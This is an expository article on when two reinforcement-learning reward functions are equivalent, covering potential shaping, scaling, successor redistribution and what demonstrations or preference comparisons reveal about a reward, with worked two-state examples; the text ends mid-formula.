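# When two learned reward functions are equivalent, and how the answer depends on the language that specifies them

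## Reward functions and what it means for two to be equivalent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that act in steps and receive a number, the reward, after each one. A reward function is the rule that produces those numbers. It represents the agent's goal, which is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Sometimes an engineer can write the rule down, such as one point for every game won, but often nobody can, and a program has to estimate it from what people do or what they say they prefer.

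More than one reward function fits any given goal. For example, doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is best. How drastic a change to a reward function looks does not reliably indicate whether it will alter behaviour. Anyone who learns a reward function from data, or compares two learned ones, therefore has to decide when two reward functions count as equivalent.

### Environments, policies and returns

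An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. Textbooks usually combine these with a reward function and a discount factor to form a Markov decision process. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) separate the environment from the statement of the objective to compare different ways of stating objectives in the same environment. Deciding whether two reward functions are equivalent requires the same separation.

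A reward function assigns a number to each transition, that is, to each triple of state, action and next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy in an environment produces a trajectory, an unending sequence of states and actions with a reward at every step. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

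where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting makes a reward count for less the later it comes, and it keeps the infinite sum finite. Chance can enter through the policy and through the environment, so what a policy has is an expected return, the average over the trajectories it may produce. Ranking all policies by expected return gives the policy ordering.

Take an environment with two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay or go to B, and it never leaves B. Let the discount factor be 0.5, and let the reward function R1 pay 1 for each step of staying in A, 0 for the step from A to B, and 3 for each step in B. An agent that goes at once collects

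0 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 + … = 3,

because 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … adds up to 1. An agent that stays forever collects

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2.

So going is better, and waiting first is a waste: one step of delay brings the return down to 2.5, two steps to 2.25.

A policy here is determined by the probability p that the agent goes when it is in A. Let V be the policy's expected return. With probability 1 − p the agent stays, collects 1, and is in A again one step later, which is worth V/2 after discounting. With probability p it goes, and the rewards in B are worth 3. Hence V = (1 − p)(1 + V/2) + 3p, which gives V = (2 + 4p)/(1 + p). This increases from 2 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1, so policies with higher p are better under R1.

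### Learning a reward from demonstrations or comparisons

Learning a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Kang (2026) lists typical cases in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*: an economist infers what workers value from the jobs they choose, a health researcher infers how physicians weigh risk against benefit from the treatments they pick, and an engineer extracts a reward from the log of an expert driver. The log contains states, actions and next states, but no rewards.

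In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell named degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that many different rewards make the same observed policy optimal. Suppose a log from the A/B environment shows an expert going to B at once, every time. This behavior is optimal under R1, under R1 doubled, and under the reward that is 0 everywhere, since that reward makes all policies equally good.

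Real experts are less consistent, and many methods assume a soft-optimal policy, which gives every action a nonzero probability that increases exponentially with the action's value. Kang proves that two research traditions arrived at this rule from different assumptions. Econometricians assume that the expert maximises reward plus a random private shock, while machine learning researchers assume that the expert earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. When the shocks and the bonus are on matching scales, both models produce the same distribution of data, so no amount of behavioural data can show which assumption is true.

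Comparisons are the other main source of data. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. To fit a reward to the answers, they assumed that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)),

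where S₁ and S₂ are the undiscounted sums of the reward over each clip, and looked for the reward under which the recorded answers were most probable. Under R1, a clip of two steps of staying in A scores 1 + 1 = 2, and a clip of going to B and spending one step there scores 0 + 3 = 3. Somebody whose choices followed R1 would pick the second clip with probability e³/(e² + e³), about 0.73. Now add 10 to every reward. The scores become 22 and 23, and the probability is still 0.73. Comparing clips of equal length can never reveal the added constant. Christiano and colleagues remark that the position of the rewards is "underdetermined", and they rescale the learned reward to have mean zero.

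The same choice model is widely used for language models, with pairs of answers to a prompt in place of pairs of clips. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) also conclude from this model that pairwise data identify only differences between rewards.

### Equivalence relative to a test

In each of these cases two different rewards lead to the same something: the same optimal policy, or the same table of choice probabilities. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make a definition out of this. Pick anything that one can compute from a reward function and call it f. Then R1 and another reward R2 are equivalent with respect to f exactly when

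f(R1) = f(R2).

As with equality, every reward function is equivalent to itself, R2 is equivalent to R1 whenever R1 is equivalent to R2, and if R1 is equivalent to R2 and R2 to R3, then R1 is equivalent to R3. Therefore, f divides the set of reward functions into classes, with each reward function in exactly one class. Skalse and colleagues call this division the invariance partition of f.

Which rewards end up together depends on f. Here are four for the A/B environment:

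| Reward | Staying in A | Going to B | Each step in B | Return of going at once | Return of staying forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| R1 doubled | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Lump sum | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let f be the return of every trajectory that starts in A. Then R1 and the lump-sum reward are equivalent, because the lump-sum reward gives 3 when the agent goes and R1 gives the same amount spread over time, however long the agent stayed first. This is a case of potential shaping, which changes a reward by adding and subtracting values attached to states. R1 doubled is not equivalent to either of them. If f is instead the policy ordering, all three are equivalent, and only the zero reward, which ranks all policies equally, is in a different class.

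The policy ordering divides reward functions into just three classes in this environment. Suppose a reward function gives a for staying, b for going and c for each step in B. Staying forever returns 2a, going at once returns b + c, and the expected return moves steadily from 2a to b + c as p rises from 0 to 1. The ordering therefore depends only on whether b + c is larger than, smaller than or equal to 2a.

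Some natural notions of sameness do not have the form f(R1) = f(R2). One example is "the two rewards have an optimal policy in common". R1 and the zero reward share an optimal policy, since going at once is optimal under both. The zero reward and a reward that is positive only for staying also share one, since staying forever is optimal under both. But R1 and the stay-only reward share none, so the relation is not transitive and does not divide rewards into equivalence classes. Skalse and colleagues face this problem with demonstrations from an optimal expert. They assume that the expert takes every optimal action with nonzero probability, so the demonstrated policy reveals the whole set of optimal policies, which can serve as f.

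### When one partition refines another

A test f refines a test g if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g, so each class of f lies inside a class of g. For example, returns refine the policy ordering, because anyone who knows the environment and the return of every trajectory from A can average the returns and rank the policies without consulting the reward again. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that if one can compute g from f, then f refines g, and g has all of f's ambiguity.

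Let f stand for what the data reveal and g for what somebody wants to compute from the learned reward, such as an optimal policy. With unlimited data, a learner can narrow the true reward down to its equivalence class under f, but no further. If f refines g, every reward in that class gives the right g, so the learned reward is good enough despite the remaining ambiguity. Otherwise, a learner may fit the data perfectly and still get g wrong. This reasoning assumes infinite data and a correct model of how the data arise, and Skalse and colleagues concede that human demonstrators rarely match the models exactly.

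This relation may not hold between two tests in either direction. In the A/B environment, the return from staying forever determines only a, and the return from going at once determines only b + c. Knowing both returns is enough to tell which course is better, but knowing just one is not.

### Expression and meaning

The definition works for any f, so it does not settle which f captures what a reward *means*. To address this, Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, what the expression refers to. An active sentence and its passive counterpart differ in form but describe the same event. Goals can differ in the same way. Eating out less and cooking at home more express roughly the same aim, though the second may be easier to plan with.

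Abel and Ho treat rewards as syntax. A reward of 7, in their example, means nothing until somebody supplies a rule that links rewards to preferences over behaviour. The rule must say how single rewards combine into a value, usually as the expected discounted sum, and how values give rise to preferences, usually by ranking policies by their value from the start. On this account, the meaning is the preference rather than the value. Abel and Ho appeal here to von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem, by which a preference over gambles that satisfies certain axioms fixes a utility function only up to a positive factor and an added constant. For example, going and staying have values of 3 and 2 under R1, and 6 and 4 when R1 is doubled, but both pairs of values refer to the same preference.

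There are other ways to complete the rule. In earlier work that Abel and Ho review, the preference is a bare division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a reward expresses the division if every acceptable policy has a higher value from the start than every unacceptable one. (Rewards that read only the latest transition cannot express every such division.)

Abel and Ho are not quite consistent about what the meaning of a reward function is. They mostly treat it as the ordering of all policies, but when they offer potential shaping as an example of a change in form that preserves meaning, they describe the meaning as the optimal behaviour. In the A/B environment this makes no difference, since both definitions produce the same three classes. If the agent had a third option in A, such as a dead end, the definitions would produce different classes, because two reward functions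 can agree that going to B is best and disagree about whether the dead end is better than staying. Subramani and colleagues use the ordering because training often fails to find an optimal policy, and then it matters how the objective ranks the policies that training does find. The ordering looks like the better default, and it also determines which policies are optimal.

### Language, rule of interpretation and environment

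Whether two rewards are equivalent depends on the language in which rewards are written, the rule that turns an expression into a preference over policies, and the environment in which the policies run. Subramani and colleagues call the language and the rule together a formalism, which yields a set of possible policy orderings for any given environment. In the formula f(R1) = f(R2), the language is the set that contains R1 and R2, while the rule and the environment are part of f. Skalse and colleagues note that their f often depends on the transition probabilities, the starting distribution and the discount factor, and that they do not always state this dependence.

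If the language allows only rewards that depend on the current state, each step taken in A gives a reward of x, whatever the action, and each step in B gives y. This excludes R1, which gives different rewards for staying in A and leaving it. Staying in A forever returns 2x and going to B at once returns x + y, so the returns determine both x and y, and no two different rewards in this language have the same returns. The ambiguity between a reward spread over many steps and one given all at once disappears, because this language cannot express the second.

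Equivalence depends just as much on the rule of interpretation. If the discount factor falls from 0.5 to 0.2 while R1, the lump-sum reward and the environment stay the same, going at once returns 0.75 under R1 and staying forever returns 1.25, so staying is better. Under the lump-sum reward, going still returns 3 and staying returns 1.25, so going is better. The two rewards now have different optimal actions at A, although they agreed on every trajectory from A when the discount factor was 0.5.

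Whether two reward functions are equivalent can depend on the environment. The description of R1 doesn't specify a reward for moving from B back to A, because the agent never makes that move. One version of R1 could assign it a reward of 0 and another a reward of 100. No policy ever receives either reward, so the two versions give the same returns. But if the environment changes to allow the move, going back and forth between A and B yields a reward of 100 on every other step under the second version and nothing under the first.

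## Changes to a reward that leave policies in the same order

Each trajectory from A has the same return under R1 as under the lump-sum reward. Potential shaping turns one reward into the other and keeps policies in the same order in every environment.

### Potential shaping

Choose a number Φ(s) for each state s, and call it the potential of that state. Potential shaping replaces a reward function R with

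R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. On each step the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves.

Let A have potential 0 and B potential 6. With a discount factor of 0.5, the three rewards of R1 become

- staying in A: 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 1
- going to B: 0 + 0.5 × 6 − 0 = 3
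- each step in B: 3 + 0.5 × 6 − 6 = 0

This lump-sum reward is R2. A reader would probably describe the goal of R1 as "be in B" and the goal of R2 as "move to B". In this environment, both phrases describe the same objective.

To see why this works in general, add up the extra terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂), γ³Φ(s₃) and so on each occur once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel in what is known as a telescoping sum. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every trajectory by Φ(s₀), the potential of its first state. The policy does not affect where the agent starts, so the expected returns of all policies change by the same amount and their order stays the same. The argument does not use transition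 probabilities, so it holds in every environment with the same discount factor.

The argument requires γⁿΦ(sₙ) to approach 0 as n grows. It always does with finitely many states, but Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, point out that it may not with infinitely many. In a variation on their example, two endless corridors lead away from a starting state. The potential is 0 at the start and all along the left corridor, and 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on along the right one. If the original reward is 0 everywhere and γ is 0.5, the shaped reward is 0 for each step to the left and 1 for each step to the right. Shaping therefore gives the agent a reason to prefer the right corridor, which it didn't have before, because the potential grows as fast as discounting shrinks it and γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't approach 0.

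Tasks that stop after a finite number of steps need a similar precaution. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) specifies that every terminal state in such tasks must have a potential of 0. If the A/B task ended after one step, staying would be better under R1, with a reward of 1 against 0 for going, but going would be better under R2, with a reward of 3 against 1 for staying. The order changes because shaping adds 3 to the reward for entering B and subtracts it over later steps, which the agent would not reach.

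### What Ng, Harada and Russell proved

Shaping started as a training technique. An agent rewarded only at the goal may wander for a long time before reaching it, so engineers add smaller rewards for progress. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 described teaching animals complex behaviour through simpler steps.

Carelessly chosen bonuses can change the goal. In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for riding towards the target but forgot to penalise riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen illustrates the mistake with a bicycle on a short line of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer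 adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so rocking back and forth earns 1 per round trip. Without discounting, enough round trips earn more than reaching the goal.

Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line fix this. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now loses 3, so the total reward for a round trip is −2, the same as without the bonus. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) states that the added rewards must sum to zero around every cycle in the undiscounted case.

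Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping, which adds a term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, preserves the optimal policy. (According to *Reward Shaping*, the operations researcher Evan Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.) Ng and his coauthors also proved that a designer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities can safely add a fixed term to any reward function only if the term has this form. For any other term F(s, a, s′), there is some environment and some reward for which adding F makes a suboptimal policy optimal under the new reward.

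The zero reward shows where this comes from. Every policy is optimal under it, so if F is safe, every policy must also be optimal under F alone, whatever the environment. Now suppose that two trajectories from the same state had different returns under F. In an environment where the agent can choose between them, one choice would be better than the other, and F would not be safe. So all trajectories from a state s must have the same return under F; call it g(s). The return of a trajectory that begins with a step from s to s′ is the reward for that step plus the discounted return from s′, which means that

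g(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γg(s′).

Setting Φ = −g and rearranging gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This necessity result covers only terms that a designer adds without looking at the reward, so it does not rule out doubling every reward, which Ng and colleagues list as a separate harmless change. It also assumes that the added terms must be harmless in every environment. For one particular reward in one known environment, many more changes are harmless.

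Someone designing rewards for a robot on a grid may not know where the walls are but still know that the robot cannot jump from one corner to the other. The 1999 proof assumes that any transition might be possible, so it leaves open whether such partial knowledge makes other terms safe to add. Jenner and colleagues proved that it does not, as long as the environment might let the agent choose its next state. This means that if two next states are possible from the same state, there must be two different actions that could lead to them. They leave to future work whether an even weaker condition would be enough.

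The telescoping argument works from any state s, so shaping lowers the value of every policy from s, and of every action in s, by Φ(s). This preserves the best policy and also the gap in value between two actions in the same state, or between a policy and the best one. Klassen notes that a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is therefore nearly optimal for the original.

Equivalent rewards can differ in how easy they are to learn from. If each state's potential is the highest expected return available from it, the best attainable return under the shaped reward is 0 from every state. For R1, these potentials are 3 for A and 6 for B, and the shaped reward is −0.5 for staying in A and 0 for everything else. An agent can then identify the best action from the next reward alone. Parr points out that a badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration, although the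 optimal policy stays the same.

### Scaling and successor redistribution

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same number c > 0. This multiplies every policy's expected return by c, so the policies stay in the same order.

Adding a constant k to every reward is a case of potential shaping in which every state has the potential k/(γ − 1). The shaping term is then γk/(γ − 1) − k/(γ − 1) = k on every step. In the A/B environment, for example, giving both states a potential of −20 adds 10 to each reward and 20 to every return. This only works for trajectories that never end. If the agent can end an episode early, a bonus of 10 per step gives it a reason to keep going. Terminal states must also have potential 0, so the potential can't be k/(γ − 1) in every state.

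The remaining change comes from chance. A reward function that reads the next state can pay different amounts for different outcomes of the same action. Successor redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues introduced, is any change from R to R′ that satisfies

E[R′(s, a, S′)] = E[R(s, a, S′)] for every state s and action a,

where E is the average over the possible next states S′. It can raise the reward for one outcome if it lowers the reward for another in proportion to their probabilities. Single trajectories may then have different returns, but the expected return of each policy is exactly what it was, since a policy chooses the action and has no say in the outcome. Rewards for transitions of probability 0, such as the move from B back to A, do not enter into the average at all, so they can change freely.

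A redistribution that leaves policies in the same order under one set of transition probabilities may reorder them under another. Shaping doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, but it does depend on the discount factor.

### When two rewards rank all policies alike

Shaping, scaling and redistribution all preserve the policy ordering. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that nothing else does: in a given environment, two reward functions R and R′ produce the same policy ordering if and only if

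R′(s, a, s′) = c·R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + Z(s, a, s′)

for some positive number c, some potential Φ and some function Z whose average over next states is 0 for every state and action. The result first appeared in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It assumes finitely many states and actions, a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, and that the agent can reach every state. Under these assumptions, if two rewards agree on the policy ordering for one starting distribution, they agree for all of them.

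One direction is easy to prove. Scaling by a positive constant c multiplies every policy's expected return by c, shaping adds the same constant to each return, and redistribution leaves them unchanged. So if J(π) and J′(π) are the expected returns of policy π under R and R′, then J′(π) = cJ(π) + b for some constant b, and the policies stay in the same order.

The other direction is to show that no other change preserves the order of policies. The main tool is a policy's occupancy measure, which has one entry for each transition (s, a, s′). The entry is the expected number of times the policy makes that transition, with a transition at step t counted as γᵗ. The expected return is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for its transition. Since the occupancy measure depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, the expected return is linear in the reward.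 It is also linear in the occupancy measure.

In the A/B environment the occupancy measure has three entries that matter:

| Policy | Staying in A | Going to B | Steps in B | Return under R1 | Return under R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go at once | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Go with probability 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stay forever | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The middle row is halfway between the other two. As p goes from 0 to 1, the occupancy measures form a line segment, and a linear function on a segment can only rise, fall or stay flat. So there are only three classes of reward in this environment, grouped by how they order policies.

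Most environments offer more freedom. If there are |S| states and |A| actions, a policy has |A| − 1 free probabilities in each state, and |S|(|A| − 1) in total. Skalse and Abate prove that the occupancy measures of policies that give every action a positive probability fill an open region with that many dimensions, meaning that from any point in the region it is possible to move a little way in every direction. (The proof shows that the map from these policies to occupancy measures is continuous and never sends two of them to the same point, and then applies a theorem of topology called invariance of domain.)

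From here the argument is mostly geometry. The policies that tie at a given expected return form a flat slice through the region, and the slices for different returns are parallel. If two rewards rank all policies alike, they have the same ties and therefore the same slices, and their returns increase in the same direction across them. Two linear functions with this property can differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so J′ = cJ + b with c > 0. (If every policy ties under both rewards, this holds trivially.)

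The rest of the proof transforms R into R′, first by multiplying R by c, then by applying shaping with potential −b in every possible starting state and 0 elsewhere, which adds b to each expected return. The new reward gives every policy the same expected return as R′. Skalse and Abate finish the proof by showing that two rewards with identical expected returns for all policies can differ only by redistribution and by shaping whose potential averages 0 over the starting states.

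They do this by counting dimensions. A reward function is a list of |S|²|A| numbers. Among the occupancy measures there are |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 linearly independent ones, and each fixes one linear combination of those numbers. A reward can therefore change in

|S|²|A| − |S|(|A| − 1) − 1

independent directions without affecting any expected return. Redistribution supplies |S||A|(|S| − 1) of these directions, and shaping with an average starting potential of 0 supplies another |S| − 1. The two kinds of change have nothing in common except the change that does nothing, so their dimensions add up, and the total is exactly the number above. No direction is left over for any other kind of change.

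The A/B environment can be used to check the count. Only three transitions are possible, so a reward there is a list of three numbers. The occupancy measures lie on a segment and include two linearly independent lists, which leaves 3 − 2 = 1 direction in which the reward can change without changing expected returns. The environment is deterministic, so there is nothing to redistribute among possible transitions, and the one direction corresponds to changing the potential of B. Raising that potential moves reward from the steps in B to the move into B. The rewards with the same expected returns as R1 are those that give 1 for staying, t for going and 3 − t for each step in B. R1 is the case t = 0, and R2 is the case t = 3.

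The theorem is complete only for rewards that depend on a state, an action and a next state. If the reward can also depend on the time step, the potential can change with time. Adding γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) at step t also produces a telescoping sum. Jenner and colleagues derive this known extension from their framework.

### When two rewards share their optimal policies

If only the best policies matter, a reward has more room to change. Skalse and colleagues define an optimality-preserving transformation from R to R′ as follows. There must be a function ψ that assigns a number to each state, such that for every state s and action a,

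E[R′(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R. To build such an R′, choose any ψ. Then set the rewards of each optimal action so that its immediate reward plus the discounted ψ of the next state averages exactly ψ(s), and set the rewards of every other action so that it falls short, by as much or as little as desired.

Two reward functions R and R′ have the same set of optimal policies if and only if they differ by an optimality-preserving transformation. An optimal policy here is one that takes only optimal actions, including in states it never visits. The condition on ψ requires ψ(s) to be the largest value, over all actions, of the expected immediate reward under R′ plus the discounted ψ of the next state. This is the Bellman optimality equation for R′, and its only solution is the highest expected return from each state under R′. The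 actions that attain this largest value are therefore optimal under R′, and by definition they are also the optimal actions under R. Conversely, if R and R′ have the same optimal actions, the optimal values under R′ can serve as ψ.

This theorem is less informative than the one about policy orderings. Skalse and colleagues say they designed the definition to fit the Bellman equation, and applying it requires already knowing which actions are optimal under R. The policy-ordering theorem breaks every permitted change into three simple operations that one can carry out without solving for an optimal policy.

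Shaping, scaling and redistribution all leave the optimal policies unchanged, but so do some other changes. An environment with one state and three actions shows this. Every action returns the agent to the same state, so a reward function is a list of three numbers, one for each action. With a discount factor of 0.5, a policy's expected return is twice its average reward per step.

| Payoffs | Ranking of single actions | Even mix of first and third, compared with second |
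|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | first, second, third | 1 against 1: tie |
| (2, 0, 1) | first, third, second | 1.5 against 0: mix is better |
| (3, 1, 0) | first, second, third | 1.5 against 1: mix is better |
| (5, 3, 1) | first, second, third | 3 against 3: tie |

Always taking the first action is the only optimal policy in each row, so all four rewards have the same optimal policy. For the change from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 0, 1), the function ψ is the single number 4. The first action gives 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, which equals ψ, while the second and third give only 2 and 3. But the second action is the next best under (2, 1, 0) and the worst under (2, 0, 1).

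The rewards (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0) are harder to tell apart because they rank the single actions in the same order. However, they rank some random policies differently. A policy that takes the first and third actions with probability 1/2 each ties with the second action under (2, 1, 0) but beats it under (3, 1, 0). Under (3, 1, 0), a policy that takes the first action with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 2/3 ties with the second action.

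The policy-ordering theorem leads to the same conclusion without comparing any policies. With one state, shaping can only add a constant, and there is only one possible outcome, so redistribution does nothing. Two lists of payoffs are therefore equivalent only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, which preserves the ratio between the gaps. The gaps between successive payoffs are 1 and 1 in (2, 1, 0) and 2 and 2 in (5, 3, 1), so these lists give the same policy ordering. The gaps in (3, 1, 0) are 2 and 1, so it gives a different ordering. If the ranking covered only policies that always take the same action, (3, 1, 0) would be equivalent to the other two, so the equivalence class of a reward also depends on which policies are ranked.

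## What different kinds of data reveal about a reward

In the framework of Skalse and colleagues, a source of data is good enough for a given use if it refines that use, meaning that any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same result, such as the same policy ordering or the same optimal policies. The question for each source is therefore which changes to a reward leave the data unchanged. For example, a source fixes the reward "up to shaping" if two rewards produce the same data exactly when shaping turns one into the other. Except where noted, the results below assume finitely many states and actions, a known environment and unlimited data.

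### Action values and demonstrations

The action value Q(s, a) of a policy is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It equals the expected reward for the first step plus the discounted action value at the next, so

E[R(s, a, S′)] = Q(s, a) − γE[Q(S′, A′)],

where S′ is the next state and A′ the action that the policy takes there. Someone who knows all the action values can compute the right-hand side and so learn the average reward for each state and action. How this average divides among the possible next states has no effect on Q. Action values therefore fix the reward up to successor redistribution.

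Demonstrations contain less information. A soft-optimal expert takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where the positive number β is larger for experts who choose better actions more consistently. For two actions a and b in the same state,

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)).

A learner who knows β can infer the differences between action values in a state s, but not their common level. Shaping lowers every action value in s by Φ(s), so it changes only that level. Skalse and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, whether or not Q includes a bonus for random behaviour.

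For rewards that depend only on the state and the action, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the whole class with one formula. Take a policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any number v(s) for each state. Then

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)]

is the only reward for which π is soft-optimal and the states have the values v(s), counting the bonus for randomness. (If every v(s) is 0, the reward is just the logarithm of the policy, divided by β.) With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, and the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state.

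Kang traces this result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 and also showed how to remove the ambiguity. Their method requires knowing the reward of one action in each state. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacing the engine, and the researcher puts its cost into the model. For the known action, the formula becomes an equation for v with a single solution, which can then be used to calculate all the other rewards.

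The ambiguity is harmless if the reward is used in the same environment. Skalse and Abate point out that shaping and redistribution preserve the policy ordering, so any reward that fits a soft-optimal expert ranks all policies correctly. This holds even if the learner doesn't know β. Doubling the reward and halving β produces the same policy, so the learner can't recover the reward's scale, but the ordering doesn't depend on scale. A bigger worry is that the expert may not be soft-optimal. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people discount hyperbolically rather than exponentially and are often sensitive to risk, while most methods assume neither.

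A perfectly optimal expert reveals less about the reward than a soft-optimal expert, whose mistakes show how much worse each inferior action is. If an optimal expert takes every optimal action with positive probability, its policy determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations, which is enough to compute an optimal policy. But Skalse and Abate prove that unless the environment has just one state and two actions, some rewards with the same optimal policies order the other policies differently.

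An optimal expert may also avoid some states altogether. Rewards in those states can then take almost any value, as long as the rewards for the steps leading there are low enough that avoiding those states is still optimal. A soft-optimal expert eventually visits every state it can reach, so only the rewards of unreachable transitions remain unknown in this way.

### Returns and noisy comparisons

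Suppose somebody labels each full trajectory with its exact return. R1 and the lump-sum reward R2 from the A/B environment would produce the same labels, since they differ only by shaping and the starting state A has potential 0. In general, exact returns determine the reward up to shaping with potential 0 in every starting state, but they don't constrain the rewards of unreachable transitions. If the labels also cover fragments, which are finite stretches of behaviour that may start anywhere, they determine every reward except those of impossible transitions, because a single step is a fragment and its return is its reward.

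People find it easier to compare two trajectories than to score one. Under the exponential noise model, the probability P of preferring trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 satisfies

log(P / (1 − P)) = β(G₁ − G₂),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns. With β = 1, someone who picks the better trajectory 73% of the time is looking at a difference of 1, and someone who picks it 95% of the time is looking at a difference of 3. So the error rate measures how far apart the returns are. Noisy comparisons of full trajectories reveal every difference between returns but not the returns themselves. They fix the reward up to shaping with the same potential in all starting states, again leaving unreachable transitions free.

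If people compare fragments, they can also compare a single step with a fragment of no steps at all, whose return is 0. Let P be the probability of preferring the step. Then

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P)),

which recovers the reward of any possible transition. Under R1, for example, people would prefer a step in B to the empty fragment with probability 0.953, and log(0.953/0.047) is about 3.

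Comparisons between equally long clips don't reveal whether a constant has been added to every reward. Asking people whether a clip is better than no clip could reveal it, but it is hard to imagine asking anyone that. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) works around this problem by adding 50 pairs of clips with artificial preference labels to each dataset.

### Comparisons without noise, and choices between lotteries

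A person who compares two trajectories without error reveals only which one is better. Suppose an agent can take a sure step with a reward of 1, or a gamble that gives 3 or 0 with equal probability, and all later rewards are 0. The gamble is better because its average reward is 1.5. If the sure step gave 2 instead, the sure step would be better. Both versions rank the outcomes in the same order, so no number of noiseless comparisons can show the learner whether to gamble. Noisy comparisons can, because people would confuse rewards of 1 and 3 less often than rewards of 2 and 3.

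How much noiseless comparisons of fragments reveal depends on the environment. In the gambling example, they reveal only the order of the rewards and which ones are 0. Skalse and colleagues construct another environment, with one state and two actions that give rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives the same return as taking the second once, and a change to the rewards preserves this tie only if it preserves their ratio, so the comparisons fix the reward up to positive scaling. For noiseless comparisons of full trajectories, Skalse and colleagues prove that scaling, shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and changes to unreachable transitions go undetected, but they leave the complete list open.

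Choices between lotteries over trajectories reveal the sizes of the differences without relying on mistakes. Someone who is indifferent between the sure step and a lottery that yields 3 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise must value the sure step at 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that such choices determine the reward up to scaling and shaping with equal potentials in all starting states. Rewards on unreachable transitions remain unconstrained, as before. Noisy comparisons of full trajectories reveal exactly as much if the learner doesn't know β, because they then don't determine the scale either.

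### How far the result depends on the noise

Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data. A quick calculation shows how demanding the second assumption is. If β = 1 and the true difference is 3, a hundred answers to the same question give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.5. If the true difference is 10, people would choose the worse option about once in 22,000 answers, so a learner with a thousand answers would probably see no mistakes and estimate an infinite difference.

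More data cannot correct a wrong noise model, the rule that turns differences in reward into choice probabilities. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) concludes that recovering the reward becomes "difficult, if not impossible" when the learner does not know this rule. It proposes a method that uses only the sign of each difference.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) contains a stronger negative result. It allows people to pay more attention to some pairs than to others, and to lean towards one option by default. The log-odds for a pair are then

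attention × (difference in reward) + default.

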